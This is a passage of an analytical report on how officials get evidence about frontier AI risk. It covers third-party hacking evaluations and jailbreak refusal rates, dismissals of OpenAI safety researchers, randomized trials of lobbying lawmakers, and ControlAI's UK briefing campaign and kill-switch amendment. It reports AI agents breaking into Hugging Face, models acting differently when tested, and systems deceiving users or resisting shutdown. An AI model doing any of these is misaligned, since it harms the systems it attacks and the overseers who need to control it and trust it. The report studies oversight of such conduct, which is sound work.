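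Irregular, a private evaluator, also found a large improvement, but a less dramatic one. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests that include finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any in the top category, "elite". On Zero Energy, the older model never succeeded and the newer one always did, so an official who saw only that test might think the models had gone from no hacking skill to complete skill. Irregular's difficulty labels call for some caution too, because GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

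Officials still depend mostly on OpenAI's own figures to judge Astra's safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in a set of jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra still failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests, and a patient attacker can try more than once. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter rules to users it considers risky. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes jailbreak testing by both outsiders and OpenAI staff.

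AISI's Zero Energy results can't confirm or contradict any of this, because AISI ran the test with the safeguards off. The danger from a public model depends on both its skill and how often its safeguards fail. AISI measured Astra's skill, but the figures for its safeguards came from the company that sells it.

### Outside evaluators and the OpenAI dismissals

Some outside evaluators see more of a lab than AISI does through its hacking tests. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, examine internal records of the incident, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR published a detailed report in late August. On September 12 Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators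 more access.

Within weeks, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said talking to METR was his job, and that he believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his statement and Wang's claim that the dismissals would teach remaining staff to stay quiet. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied.

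OpenAI, however, said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, as the blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluation.

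Neither account includes enough evidence to settle the matter. A company can legitimately dismiss staff who share secrets, but it can also use a rule about secrets to remove critics. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the three mishandled, and METR's report doesn't show what passed between Korbak and METR in private.

The dismissals could weaken outside evaluation even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An evaluator working with internal records needs employees to explain them and to mention the ones it didn't know to request. After October, an OpenAI employee in Korbak's old role has a strong reason to answer only the question asked and to check with a lawyer first.

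Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord on September 29 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). They later agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026 to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Because the companies will hire the auditors themselves, the auditors' value to officials will depend on whether they can report bad news to the government without losing their contracts.

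### Why the tests show more about hacking than about takeover

Tests make officials less dependent on labs for information about what a particular model can do. After April 2026, British ministers no longer had to guess whether Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos's hacking skill for publicity, though they still depended on Anthropic for access to the model.

That dependence is worse for governments without a tester that the lab has given access. In April, they had to judge Mythos Preview from what Anthropic and AISI chose to publish. Even AISI's access wasn't guaranteed, and in September it didn't cover Mythos 5.1.

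Hacking is unusually well suited to this kind of testing. Testers can turn off a model's safeguards, tell it to attack a system, check whether it obtained the password, and repeat the attempt. A successful attack is hard to fake, but a failed one is less informative because the model may need more time or better tools. Testers can provide both and try again.

Takeover risk depends on what AI systems would do without being told to attack, perhaps over months and with many copies working together. No test can safely recreate those conditions. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere.

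Rare behavior is also hard to rule out by testing. Testers would need about 30,000 trials without an incident to be 95% confident that a model acts against its operator's wishes in fewer than one task in 10,000, and the trials would have to resemble real use. Even at a rate just below that, a company whose agents perform millions of tasks a day could see hundreds of incidents daily.

Hacking results are relevant to loss of control because an AI system that can break into a well-protected network would be harder to contain if it tried to escape. AISI's December result therefore removes one reason for confidence, but it provides no evidence that the Astra models would try to escape.

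The best evidence about loss of control comes from watching what AI agents do in ordinary work, as METR and Redwood did when they examined OpenAI's records. Labs own such records, and outside the EU an evaluator generally needs a lab's permission to see them. Officials therefore have the least independent evidence about loss of control, the risk for which they most need an outside check. They have the most about hacking, a danger the labs have been fairly open about.

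## Field experiments: does outside information change what lawmakers do?

Lobbyists mostly brief officials who are likely to listen, so briefed officials would differ from others even if briefings had no effect. Field experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who gets the information. Researchers have run only a few such experiments on lawmakers, at least one about AI.

### Emails about AI policy

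The AI trial took place in late 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six emails at random. The emails contained a story, expert information with fact sheets, or, as a comparison, only background on the think tank, and each type had one version about technological competition and another about ethics. The competition story described the rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethics story described the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

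Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting clicks on links, registrations for a webinar in December 2021, and attendance at it. They didn't measure how many offices opened the emails. Expert information increased engagement by 28% over the comparison emails and stories increased it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. The version about ethics did as well as the one about competition.

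These are relative increases, and the underlying numbers may be small, since few people click on links in unsolicited email. If 30 in every 1,000 offices had responded to the comparison email, for example, a 34% increase would raise that to about 40. A click shows only that someone in the office was curious. The trial measured whether an outside group could get legislators' attention, which is closer to gaining access than to influencing them.

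Offices in states that hadn't yet passed laws on AI responded more, which suggests that outside information is most welcome before an official has dealt with a subject. Offices in well-staffed legislatures also responded more. Schiff and Schiff (2024) point out in a later summary, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, that this is a problem, because the legislatures with the least access to information arguably need it most.

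Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) studied messages about early childcare and found that stories can undermine state legislators' support for the policies they are meant to promote. Similarly, a vivid story about AI escaping human control might get more clicks but reduce the number of votes for the policy it is meant to promote.

### What voters want, and who gets a meeting

Trials in which legislators received information about their own voters are more encouraging for campaigners. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in the summer of 2008. They then gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote the way their constituents wanted.

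Butler and Nickerson concluded that legislators want to follow public opinion more closely than they can without good polling. A district poll showing strong support for AI testing would help an advocate, but one showing indifference could lose them a vote they already had.

Legislators who received the poll results could have passed them to colleagues, which would hide part of the effect. In 2014 the political scientist Alexander Coppock allowed for this and estimated that the full effect was nearly twice as large. But in a 2016 correction, *Information Spillovers*, he reported that a coding error had treated all the legislators as equally close in ideology. With the error fixed, there wasn't enough evidence that the information had spread.

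Messages from voters have also changed votes. *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on an effective altruism forum, summarizes a 2009 trial by Daniel Bergan in New Hampshire, in which volunteers emailed randomly chosen legislators in favor of a bill. Legislators received about three messages each, and the campaign raised support for the bill by 20 percentage points. Bergan and Rick Cole later tested phone calls. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) estimates that a call from at least one constituent made legislators 11% to 12% more likely to support a bill, regardless of party or how competitive their district was.

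The direction of Bergan's results is more believable than their size. Three emails seem unlikely to change a fifth of the votes in most legislatures. New Hampshire has the largest state legislature, but even if all 424 members had taken part and the vote had been close, the margin of error would have been nearly ten points either way. Small trials also tend to exaggerate effects, because researchers and journals pay more attention to those that happen to find large ones.

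Money more clearly helps people get a meeting. In 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reported a trial in which an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, who had donated to political campaigns. The request, assigned at random, described them either as donors or only as constituents. Members of Congress and their senior staff were available to meet three to four times as often when the request mentioned donations.

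*Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a review by the education campaign group 50CAN, also concludes that being a constituent or donor helps people get a meeting, and that racial discrimination can make it harder. Kalla and Broockman didn't test whether donors were more persuasive in meetings, but their result suggests that a lab executive who gives to campaigns will often reach a more senior person than a volunteer with the same facts.

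### Research offered to mayors and aid officials

The best evidence that research can change a policy comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial with 1,818 mayors at a convention of the national confederation of municipalities. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. An instructor explained what several studies had found about the letters, showed a template, and gave the mayors a short brief to take home. About 38% of the invited mayors came.

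Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited called the municipalities. About 32% of municipalities in the comparison group were using reminder letters. Hjort and colleagues estimate that attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21. For every 100 mayors invited, whether or not they attended, about four more municipalities used the letters.

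The mayors who attended also had more accurate beliefs about how well the letters work, and so did their tax officials, who hadn't been there. This makes it more likely that the research itself had an effect, but Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that a plain recommendation from the same hosts would have worked just as well.

In a separate experiment, the researchers asked 764 Brazilian municipal officials to estimate how much an early childhood program would improve children's test scores, then showed many of them the result of a real study. On average, the officials moved about 30% of the way from their own estimate to the study's, though about a quarter didn't change their estimate. They gave larger studies more weight, but probably not as much as the extra precision justified.

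Other officials have handled evidence less well. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested 400 people recruited mostly through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only about a fifth were government policymakers; the rest were aid-agency staff and researchers. Participants predicted the effect of programs such as cash payments to families, then revised their predictions after seeing new results, some of which were hypothetical.

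Participants in Vivalt and Coville's study changed their minds more when results were better than they had expected than when they were worse. They also paid too little attention to the uncertainty in the results. Vivalt and Coville calculate that these habits could lead people to expect an effect almost 10% larger than a careful reasoner with the same starting beliefs would, with a margin of error 31% too narrow. The policymakers were initially more confident than the researchers, although they were less familiar with the programs.

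If officials also prefer good news about AI, those who hope it will bring growth may give too little weight to evidence of danger. But Hjort and colleagues looked for this preference among Brazilian officials and didn't find it, so it may not be general.

Vivalt and Coville found that people took better account of uncertainty when they saw the number of observations than when they saw a statistical range. An official reading about the AI Security Institute's test of Mythos would probably learn more from "three of ten attempts" than from "30%, with a range from 7% to 65%".

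### Four lobbying trials that found no effect

Lobbyists have been less successful than voters or researchers at changing what lawmakers do. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) worked with three lobbyists in two state legislatures, one in the South with few staff and one in the North with many. Each lobbyist gave randomly chosen legislators factual information about real bills or budget items. Camp and his colleagues then checked whether those legislators publicly supported the measures.

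| Trial | Who lobbied, and how | Public support measured | Support without the information | Support with it | Adjusted effect, in points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South, March 2016 | Volunteer veterans' advocate, in person | Cosponsoring a bill | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (−5.3 to 2.9) |
| North, May 2016 | A college's staff lobbyist, by email | Tweeting | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (−4.1 to 1.3) |
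| North, January 2017 | The same lobbyist, by email and post | Tweeting | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (−4.2 to 2.4) |
| North, March 2018 | President of a trade association, by email | Tweeting | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The ranges are consistent with a small benefit but not a large one. In the first three trials, an average gain of more than about three points would be surprising. Two rounds of lobbying did no better than one. In 2017, 1.2% of legislators who received the college's information in both 2016 and 2017 supported its programs, compared with 2.4% of those who received it in neither year.

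Unread emails can't fully explain this. The veterans' advocate, who had good relationships in the legislature, met face to face with 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him. In the North, some offices replied to the emails, and one legislator wrote that he was "on board" and talking to the chair of the higher education committee. He may have been doing what the lobbyist wanted without tweeting about it.

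The trials also tested something narrower than lobbying in general. In both trials with the college lobbyist, every legislator got an email asking for a tweet, and only the research sheet was randomly assigned, so those trials measured the effect of adding evidence to a request, not the effect of the request itself. Camp and colleagues also left out some party leaders and committee heads in the North, whose support may matter most, partly because the lobbyist needed to be sure of reaching them. The lobbying also came after the bills' content was largely settled, so it couldn't test whether a lobbyist can influence what goes into a bill.

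Camp and colleagues mention two other trials with mixed results. Yan's 2020 trial found that a phone call from an interest group's staff made state legislators no more likely to support its bill, though it found some evidence that calls from constituents increased support. In a 2022 trial by Christian Grose and colleagues, taking legislative staff to dinner to lobby them about an education budget item increased their bosses' public support for it by 12 points, while the same kind of lobbying in the capitol building had no such effect.

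### Why some trials worked

An easy request may be necessary for some kinds of persuasion, but it isn't enough. Ease might explain the successes, since tax reminders take little effort and are rarely controversial, and clicking a link takes a second. But a tweet also takes very little effort, and the Northern legislators still didn't post one.

It probably matters more whether officials are undecided and can use the information for something they already want. New Mexico's legislators wanted to be re-elected and didn't know what their districts thought of the governor's proposals. Brazilian mayors wanted more tax revenue, and most weren't using the letters. The Northern legislators, by contrast, already sent form letters praising education, so they may not have needed a page about how many colleges had applied for grants.

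Settled party lines should make persuasion harder, but these trials provide little evidence on this because none of them randomly varied how partisan an issue was. AI was a new subject for most state legislators in 2021, and Schiff and Schiff found that ethical arguments engaged both parties. Lobbying for help for veterans and students failed, even though that cause isn't especially partisan either.

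Who delivers the information is the most plausible of the common explanations, although the evidence for it is weaker than it first appears. In Camp and colleagues' Southern trial, a nonpartisan staffer for the legislature's Veterans' Caucus gave some legislators the same information the advocate provided. Legislators cosponsored 26.7% of the bills the staffer briefed them on, compared with 16.3% without a briefing. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust staff more than lobbyists.

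But by chance, the staffer's briefings covered two popular bills unusually often. After adjusting for this, the effect falls from about ten points to 4.0, with a range from −2 to 10, so the true effect could be zero. The difference between the staffer and the advocate could also be due to chance.

A trial in the same legislature a year earlier also supports the idea. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Adam Zelizer describes meeting with about 75 legislators on behalf of a caucus and briefing each of them on four bills picked at random from 16. The briefings raised cosponsorship by about five percentage points, a 60% increase. The Brazilian mayors also heard from a host they trusted, and Yan's legislators may have listened to constituents more than to an interest group. The trials also differed in subject, country and what officials were asked to do, so they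 don't prove that the messenger made the difference. But they give a safety advocate a reason to brief a committee's own staff, who can then brief the members.

The averages could also hide rare successes. If an advocate briefs 50 legislators and one of them later writes a bill, average support across the group will barely change. The theory that lobbying mostly subsidizes allies predicts results like this. In that case, advocates would be right to keep holding meetings even if a trial that counts cosponsors shows no effect. But they would have to judge their work by the bills that resulted and show that the meetings caused them.

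### Would briefings about AI takeover work?

It is much harder to give officials evidence about takeover risk than about tax letters. The Brazilian instructor could present several randomized studies of the letters, including some from Latin America. Nobody can run a comparable study of AI takeover, and experts disagree widely about how likely it is. Advocates who say so give officials a weaker reason to act. If they leave out the disagreement, they may persuade more people at first but risk losing their trust when a company's lobbyist points it out.

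Advocates also ask for much more than a click or a tweet. Brazilian mayors risked little by sending the letters, but a legislator who votes for mandatory testing of AI models may face opposition from employers, donors and party leaders. These trials don't show that information alone can persuade an official to accept serious political damage.

Opponents also rarely had a chance to reply in these trials. In the trial on the Southern veterans' bills, no one else lobbied on the issue. On AI, the big technology companies have hundreds of lobbyists in Washington, and an official who hears from an advocate may hear from a lab the next day. A trial that measured the official's beliefs between those two conversations would overstate the lasting effect. The Brazilian study is unusual because it measured results more than a year later, but no organized industry was campaigning against tax reminders.

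State politics has changed since Schiff and Schiff sent their AI emails, when many legislators had no position to defend. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) combined a survey of 129 state legislators with case studies of debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois, and found that early bipartisanship on AI policy weakened as lobbying became more coordinated. The same emails might now get more attention, because AI is a bigger subject, but change fewer minds.

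Members of Congress, however, may not have settled their positions. LaCasse (2026) reported in September, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, that lawmakers from both parties were proposing AI policies amid concern that developers could lose control of their models. The incidents behind that concern may have left legislators looking for ideas, much as the Brazilian mayors were looking for revenue. That could help an advocate with a workable bill, even if a general warning about AI would have failed a year earlier.

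The trials on voters' opinions probably apply best to AI, because legislators can respond to those opinions without understanding or believing anything about AI. A senator who doubts that AI could take over may still vote for testing if a poll shows that her state wants it. The New Hampshire trial is therefore somewhat encouraging for ControlAI, which also organizes emails from constituents. But a legislator who is only following public opinion may change position again when public opinion changes, and industry groups can commission polls and organize phone calls too.

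No published trial appears to have measured whether a briefing changes officials' beliefs about AI takeover, or whether any change lasts. The closest evidence comes from the audience at a public event at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 60% of attendees who knew little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk afterwards, and none lowered it. Confidence also rose, even among people whose estimates stayed the same.

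The Harvard study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the questions twice or being among worried people. The audience was also already inclined to agree. A registered randomized survey, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, has a recruitment target of 1,500 people and will have better comparisons. But a survey that large probably has to rely on the general public, who, unlike lawmakers, don't vote on bills or answer to party leaders.

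A campaign group could run a better test itself. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 first briefings, 126 of them given directly to British parliamentarians. A group planning that many could list 140 lawmakers, brief a random 70 in the first six months and the rest later, and have someone independent record what both halves said and did during those six months. This would take little extra effort, since the group can't brief everyone at once anyway.

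Such a trial could still miss a useful effect. If 10% of the lawmakers on the waiting list raised loss of control in public without a briefing, about 28% of those briefed would have to do so for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Several groups would need to pool their results to detect a gain of five percentage points, about what Zelizer's briefings achieved on bills that helped veterans.

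## Briefing campaigns: what advocates' own records show

Without such a trial, the best evidence on briefings about AI takeover comes from the campaigners who give them. ControlAI, which wants an international ban on developing superintelligent AI, has published the most detailed records. By May 2026 it had collected signatures from 125 members of British legislatures, and one signatory had proposed a law to let ministers shut down a dangerous AI system. The signatures are public, so the count is probably accurate, but it is harder to tell how much ControlAI changed anyone's mind.

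### How ControlAI recruits lawmakers

The campaign tries to move each parliamentarian through five steps.

1. ControlAI writes to people it has never met. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, recalls that she first looked for parliamentarians with an interest in AI but found this slow. Writing to strangers worked better than she expected, especially when she kept following up.
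2. Those who agree get a briefing of about 45 minutes, usually from two members of staff.
3. The staff ask them to sign the campaign's statement.
4. Some signatories then speak or write publicly about the risk.
5. A few go on to ask parliamentary questions, hold debates or propose amendments.

García Martínez opens with a one-sentence statement from 2023, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and its list of signatories. The parliamentarian then gets the warning from the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as from a campaigner they have just met. She explains that developers train AI systems instead of programming them line by line, and describes experiments in which models schemed. She also points out that the makers of bridges, drugs and aircraft must show their products are safe before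 the public uses them.

ControlAI's opening argument therefore relies partly on statements by the companies it wants to restrict. Some parliamentarians object that technology executives exaggerate to attract investment. García Martínez replies that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that some lab employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. That is a good answer to the charge of hype, although it doesn't show that the warnings are correct.

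The campaign's statement repeats the 2023 warning about extinction and says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". It calls for Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. Signing is a smaller commitment than it sounds, because a member can endorse the extinction warning as a report of what experts have said, and a Labour member is asking a Labour government to do what it promised. The statement doesn't mention a ban, which ControlAI argues for separately, so the 125 signatories may not all support one.

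### What lawmakers asked

García Martínez estimated in May 2025 that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians she had met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". According to ControlAI, parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer programmed it to.

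Few of their objections were technical. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. Others doubted that governments could manage AI when they hadn't even removed videos of suicides from the internet. Some people thought an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme. Another parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now suggests practical steps earlier in the conversation.

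She advises other campaigners to use arguments that a member can repeat to a colleague, give every party the same message, and be open about what they don't know. She also advises them to decide in advance which parts of a proposal they would give up. She had expected the parties to react differently, but found that a member's background and seniority mattered more.

This advice comes from someone who has given 140 first briefings, but she had no comparison group. She can't know whether the list of famous names persuades people better than, say, the YouGov poll she also brings, in which 87% of people in Britain wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. ControlAI could test this by randomizing the order in which its briefers present the evidence.

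### The record to May 2026

The fullest figures appear in the forum post by lgonza and a co-author. By May 5, 2026, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings. Of its 125 signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and the other 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI had nine to 15 employees, about three of whom worked on briefing British parliamentarians.

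The post counts 16 months from December 2024, which gives about 94 signatories a year, or 31 per adviser. But ControlAI dates its first briefings to September 2024. Counting from then makes the period 20 months and lowers the rate to 75 a year, or 25 per adviser.

The claim that ControlAI signed up 8.9% of all parliamentarians overstates the share, which is about 7%. The House of Commons has 650 members, the House of Lords roughly 800, the Scottish Parliament 129 and the Northern Ireland Assembly 90, and the Welsh Senedd had 60 until the election of May 2026, for a total of more than 1,700. The 8.9% figure implies a total of only about 1,400, so it was apparently calculated by dividing the number of signatories from all five chambers by the membership of the two at Westminster.

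About 48.5% of people who hadn't signed before a meeting signed afterwards, compared with about one in three in May 2025. The briefings may have improved, or people briefed later may have found it easier to join colleagues who had already signed. Some people briefed early may also have signed months later.

Even if all 160 meetings had been first briefings of people who hadn't yet signed, a rate of 48.5% would have produced only about 78 signatories. The other 47 or so presumably signed by email or before their meetings began. ControlAI attributes only five to ten signatures directly to emails from constituents, so many of the rest may have come through colleagues, which would fit its account of support spreading through Parliament by itself. But some may already have agreed with the statement, so ControlAI only had to find them.

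People who accept a meeting about AI risk are also unusual. If ControlAI wrote to all 1,700 parliamentarians and persuaded 78, it would have persuaded under 5% of those it contacted, compared with 48.5% of those it briefed. The higher figure helps predict how a briefing will go once someone has agreed to it, but is a poor guide to what would happen if a campaign briefed everyone.

ControlAI reports that the coalition grew faster after the first 40 to 50 supporters. That seems right for 2025, when the total rose from around 25 in May to 100 in December, or about 11 a month. Over the next five months it rose by only five a month. The Labour MP Alex Sobel still put the coalition at "over 125" in a PoliticsHome article written after AI policy gained a seat in the cabinet in July 2026. The campaign may have run out of easy recruits, or its staff may have turned to other work.

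Fewer people took the later steps. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, who work for ControlAI, count 21 public declarations by British lawmakers about extinction or preventing superintelligence (the "ASI" of the title). They include a declaration only if ControlAI had already briefed the speaker, but the lawmaker could have made it without the briefing. They think clear numerical targets stop staff from fooling themselves about their progress. Targets make it harder to count a friendly chat as a success, but staff can still raise the number of signatures without bringing a law any closer.

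Parliament's records give better evidence of influence, because in them lawmakers credit ControlAI themselves. Parallel Parliament (2026) records that Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, opened a debate on January 29, 2026 by asking about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, and thanked ControlAI for its support. It also records that another peer had thanked the group three weeks earlier for help with a speech. ControlAI may not have changed what either peer believed, but it evidently helped them do more about it. The theory that lobbying mostly subsidizes allies predicts this kind of help.

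### The shutdown amendment

On March 18, 2026, Sobel proposed amendment NC12 to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* confirms that the group worked with him on it. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs backed it, including George Freeman, a former Conservative science minister.

Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) contains the full text of NC12, which would have allowed regulations giving the Secretary of State power to shut down a data center, or an AI system running in one, during an emergency. The power would have applied only if an AI system had helped compromise an important network and the compromise posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale harm to human life. Data centers would have had to install shutdown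 equipment and hold regular drills. The minister would have had to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days, and an operator whose premises the government closed by force could have gone to the High Court.

Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, said the amendment would also help if the government suspected that someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain. The text doesn't seem to support this, because it covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services, and applies only once a network has been compromised. A model that a lab was still training or using in-house would apparently be exempt from shutdown, though the government would have had to discuss the development of superintelligence in a report every six months.

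MPs debated the bill on June 16 but never voted on NC12. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists votes on three other amendments, all of which the Commons rejected before passing the bill. The government had not endorsed NC12, and the bill went to the House of Lords without it.

The idea returned in the Lords, where peers were calling for similar emergency powers, Kelly (2026) reported in September in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* recounts that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a "kill switch" amendment, which the government resisted on the grounds that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". Many of the models that Britons use run in foreign data centers, which a British order couldn't easily reach. That limits what the power could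 do, but it doesn't justify going without it when the dangerous system is in Britain.

On October 19 the government introduced its own AI amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) writes that what seems to be the same clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If it passes, the government could demand some of the access that AISI now gets only by agreement.

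ControlAI probably deserves little credit for this. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* cites that attack as a reason for another peer's proposals to give AISI legal powers. The government's clause also resembles a kill switch less than it resembles a different amendment from the June debate, which would have sent AISI data on AI-related incidents. ControlAI's briefings may have made some members more receptive, but the attacks explain the timing better.

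Some lawmakers have since gone further and demanded a stop to the development of superintelligent AI in Britain, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The firm also says ControlAI is working with legislators elsewhere on similar bans.

### How ControlAI compares with other campaigns

The forum post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concludes that it recruited parliamentarians unusually fast and with unusually few staff. Some of ControlAI's staff founded Torchbearer Community, the authors' group, and ControlAI commented on the draft. The authors say they published the analysis so that others could criticize it.

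Four of the eight campaigns are hard to compare on speed. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign from local councillors, while the Conservative Environment Network and Results UK counted members of long-standing groups. The table uses the post's figures for the other four, and the last column divides by the post's estimates of how many staff worked on Parliament.

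| Campaign | Signatories | Period | Signatories a year | A year per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all legislatures | 125 | 16 months | 94 | 31 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 MPs and peers | 16 months | 70 | 23 |
| People's Pledge (referendum on the EU) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 192 MPs and 54 peers | 5.5 years | 45 | 22–45 |
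| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 6–12 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (against net-zero policies) | about 50 MPs | 3 years | 17 | 8–33 |

ControlAI does well here, but less well than the post claims. The People's Pledge recruited only MPs, so the comparison should count only the MPs ControlAI signed up. There were about 46, or 35 a year, which is well under half the rate of the People's Pledge. The post also says ControlAI won more signatures per staff member than Zero Hour. That is true only if Zero Hour had at least one and a half people working on Parliament, and the post's estimate is one to two.

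The authors reply that the other campaigns had advantages ControlAI lacked. The People's Pledge had a wealthy donor as its chairman, early support from Boris Johnson, and a public that already wanted a referendum. ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament and a subject many members found outlandish. This is fair, but the authors overstate it when they say ControlAI had no celebrity supporters or existing public opinion to draw on. Its briefings rely on the famous names behind the 2023 statement, and its own poll found strong support for regulation.

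The campaigns also asked for different things. The Big Ask asked MPs to sign an early day motion, a parliamentary petition that takes almost no effort and carries almost no political risk. Zero Hour asked members to back a particular bill. The paper describes ControlAI's request as fairly demanding because signatories publicly call for specific, somewhat controversial regulation of a technically complex subject. That seems right for the first ten signatories, but the hundredth took much less risk.

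The authors chose well-known and relatively successful campaigns for the comparison. This makes it more impressive that ControlAI matched their speed, but the comparison leaves out campaigns that collected many names and achieved nothing. Even in this group, the authors credit only the Big Ask and the People's Pledge with contributing to a new law or constitutional change, and both also mobilized the public. Zero Hour, which they consider the campaign most like ControlAI, has almost twice as many signatories as ControlAI, but they don't credit it with contributing to either kind of change.

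The authors accept that signatures are not policy and that some signatories might have reached the same view without a briefing, but argue that ControlAI must have been the main cause because lawmakers have acknowledged extinction risk this strongly only in Britain. That is some evidence, but Britain also hosted the first international AI safety summit and built the largest government testing body, so its politicians already had more reason than most to think about the subject.

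### Briefings in other countries

ControlAI's results in Canada suggest that the method doesn't depend on one talented adviser. A single employee with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about six months, and several parliamentary hearings on AI risk followed. The witnesses included three ControlAI staff, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI. The hearings are good evidence of access, but Miotti and colleagues don't report any change in Canadian law.

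In the United States, one or two ControlAI employees met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices. Miotti and colleagues say this took five months, but the forum post gives the same totals for nine months, so the pace is uncertain. ControlAI's campaign in Germany is at an early stage.

An older American group, the Center for AI Policy, held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years. Its executive director, who blogged as Mass_Driver, estimated that the average staffer had only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. In passages that ControlAI quotes, he recalled that at least five offices were very surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. In April 2025 the director of a congressman's district office asked him for materials explaining what a data center was.

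The center promoted a licensing system for advanced AI, which Congress didn't adopt. It had more success with smaller requests. Three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, including one that gave a safety office more powers. Those edits are better evidence of influence than meetings are, though a draft bill may never become law.

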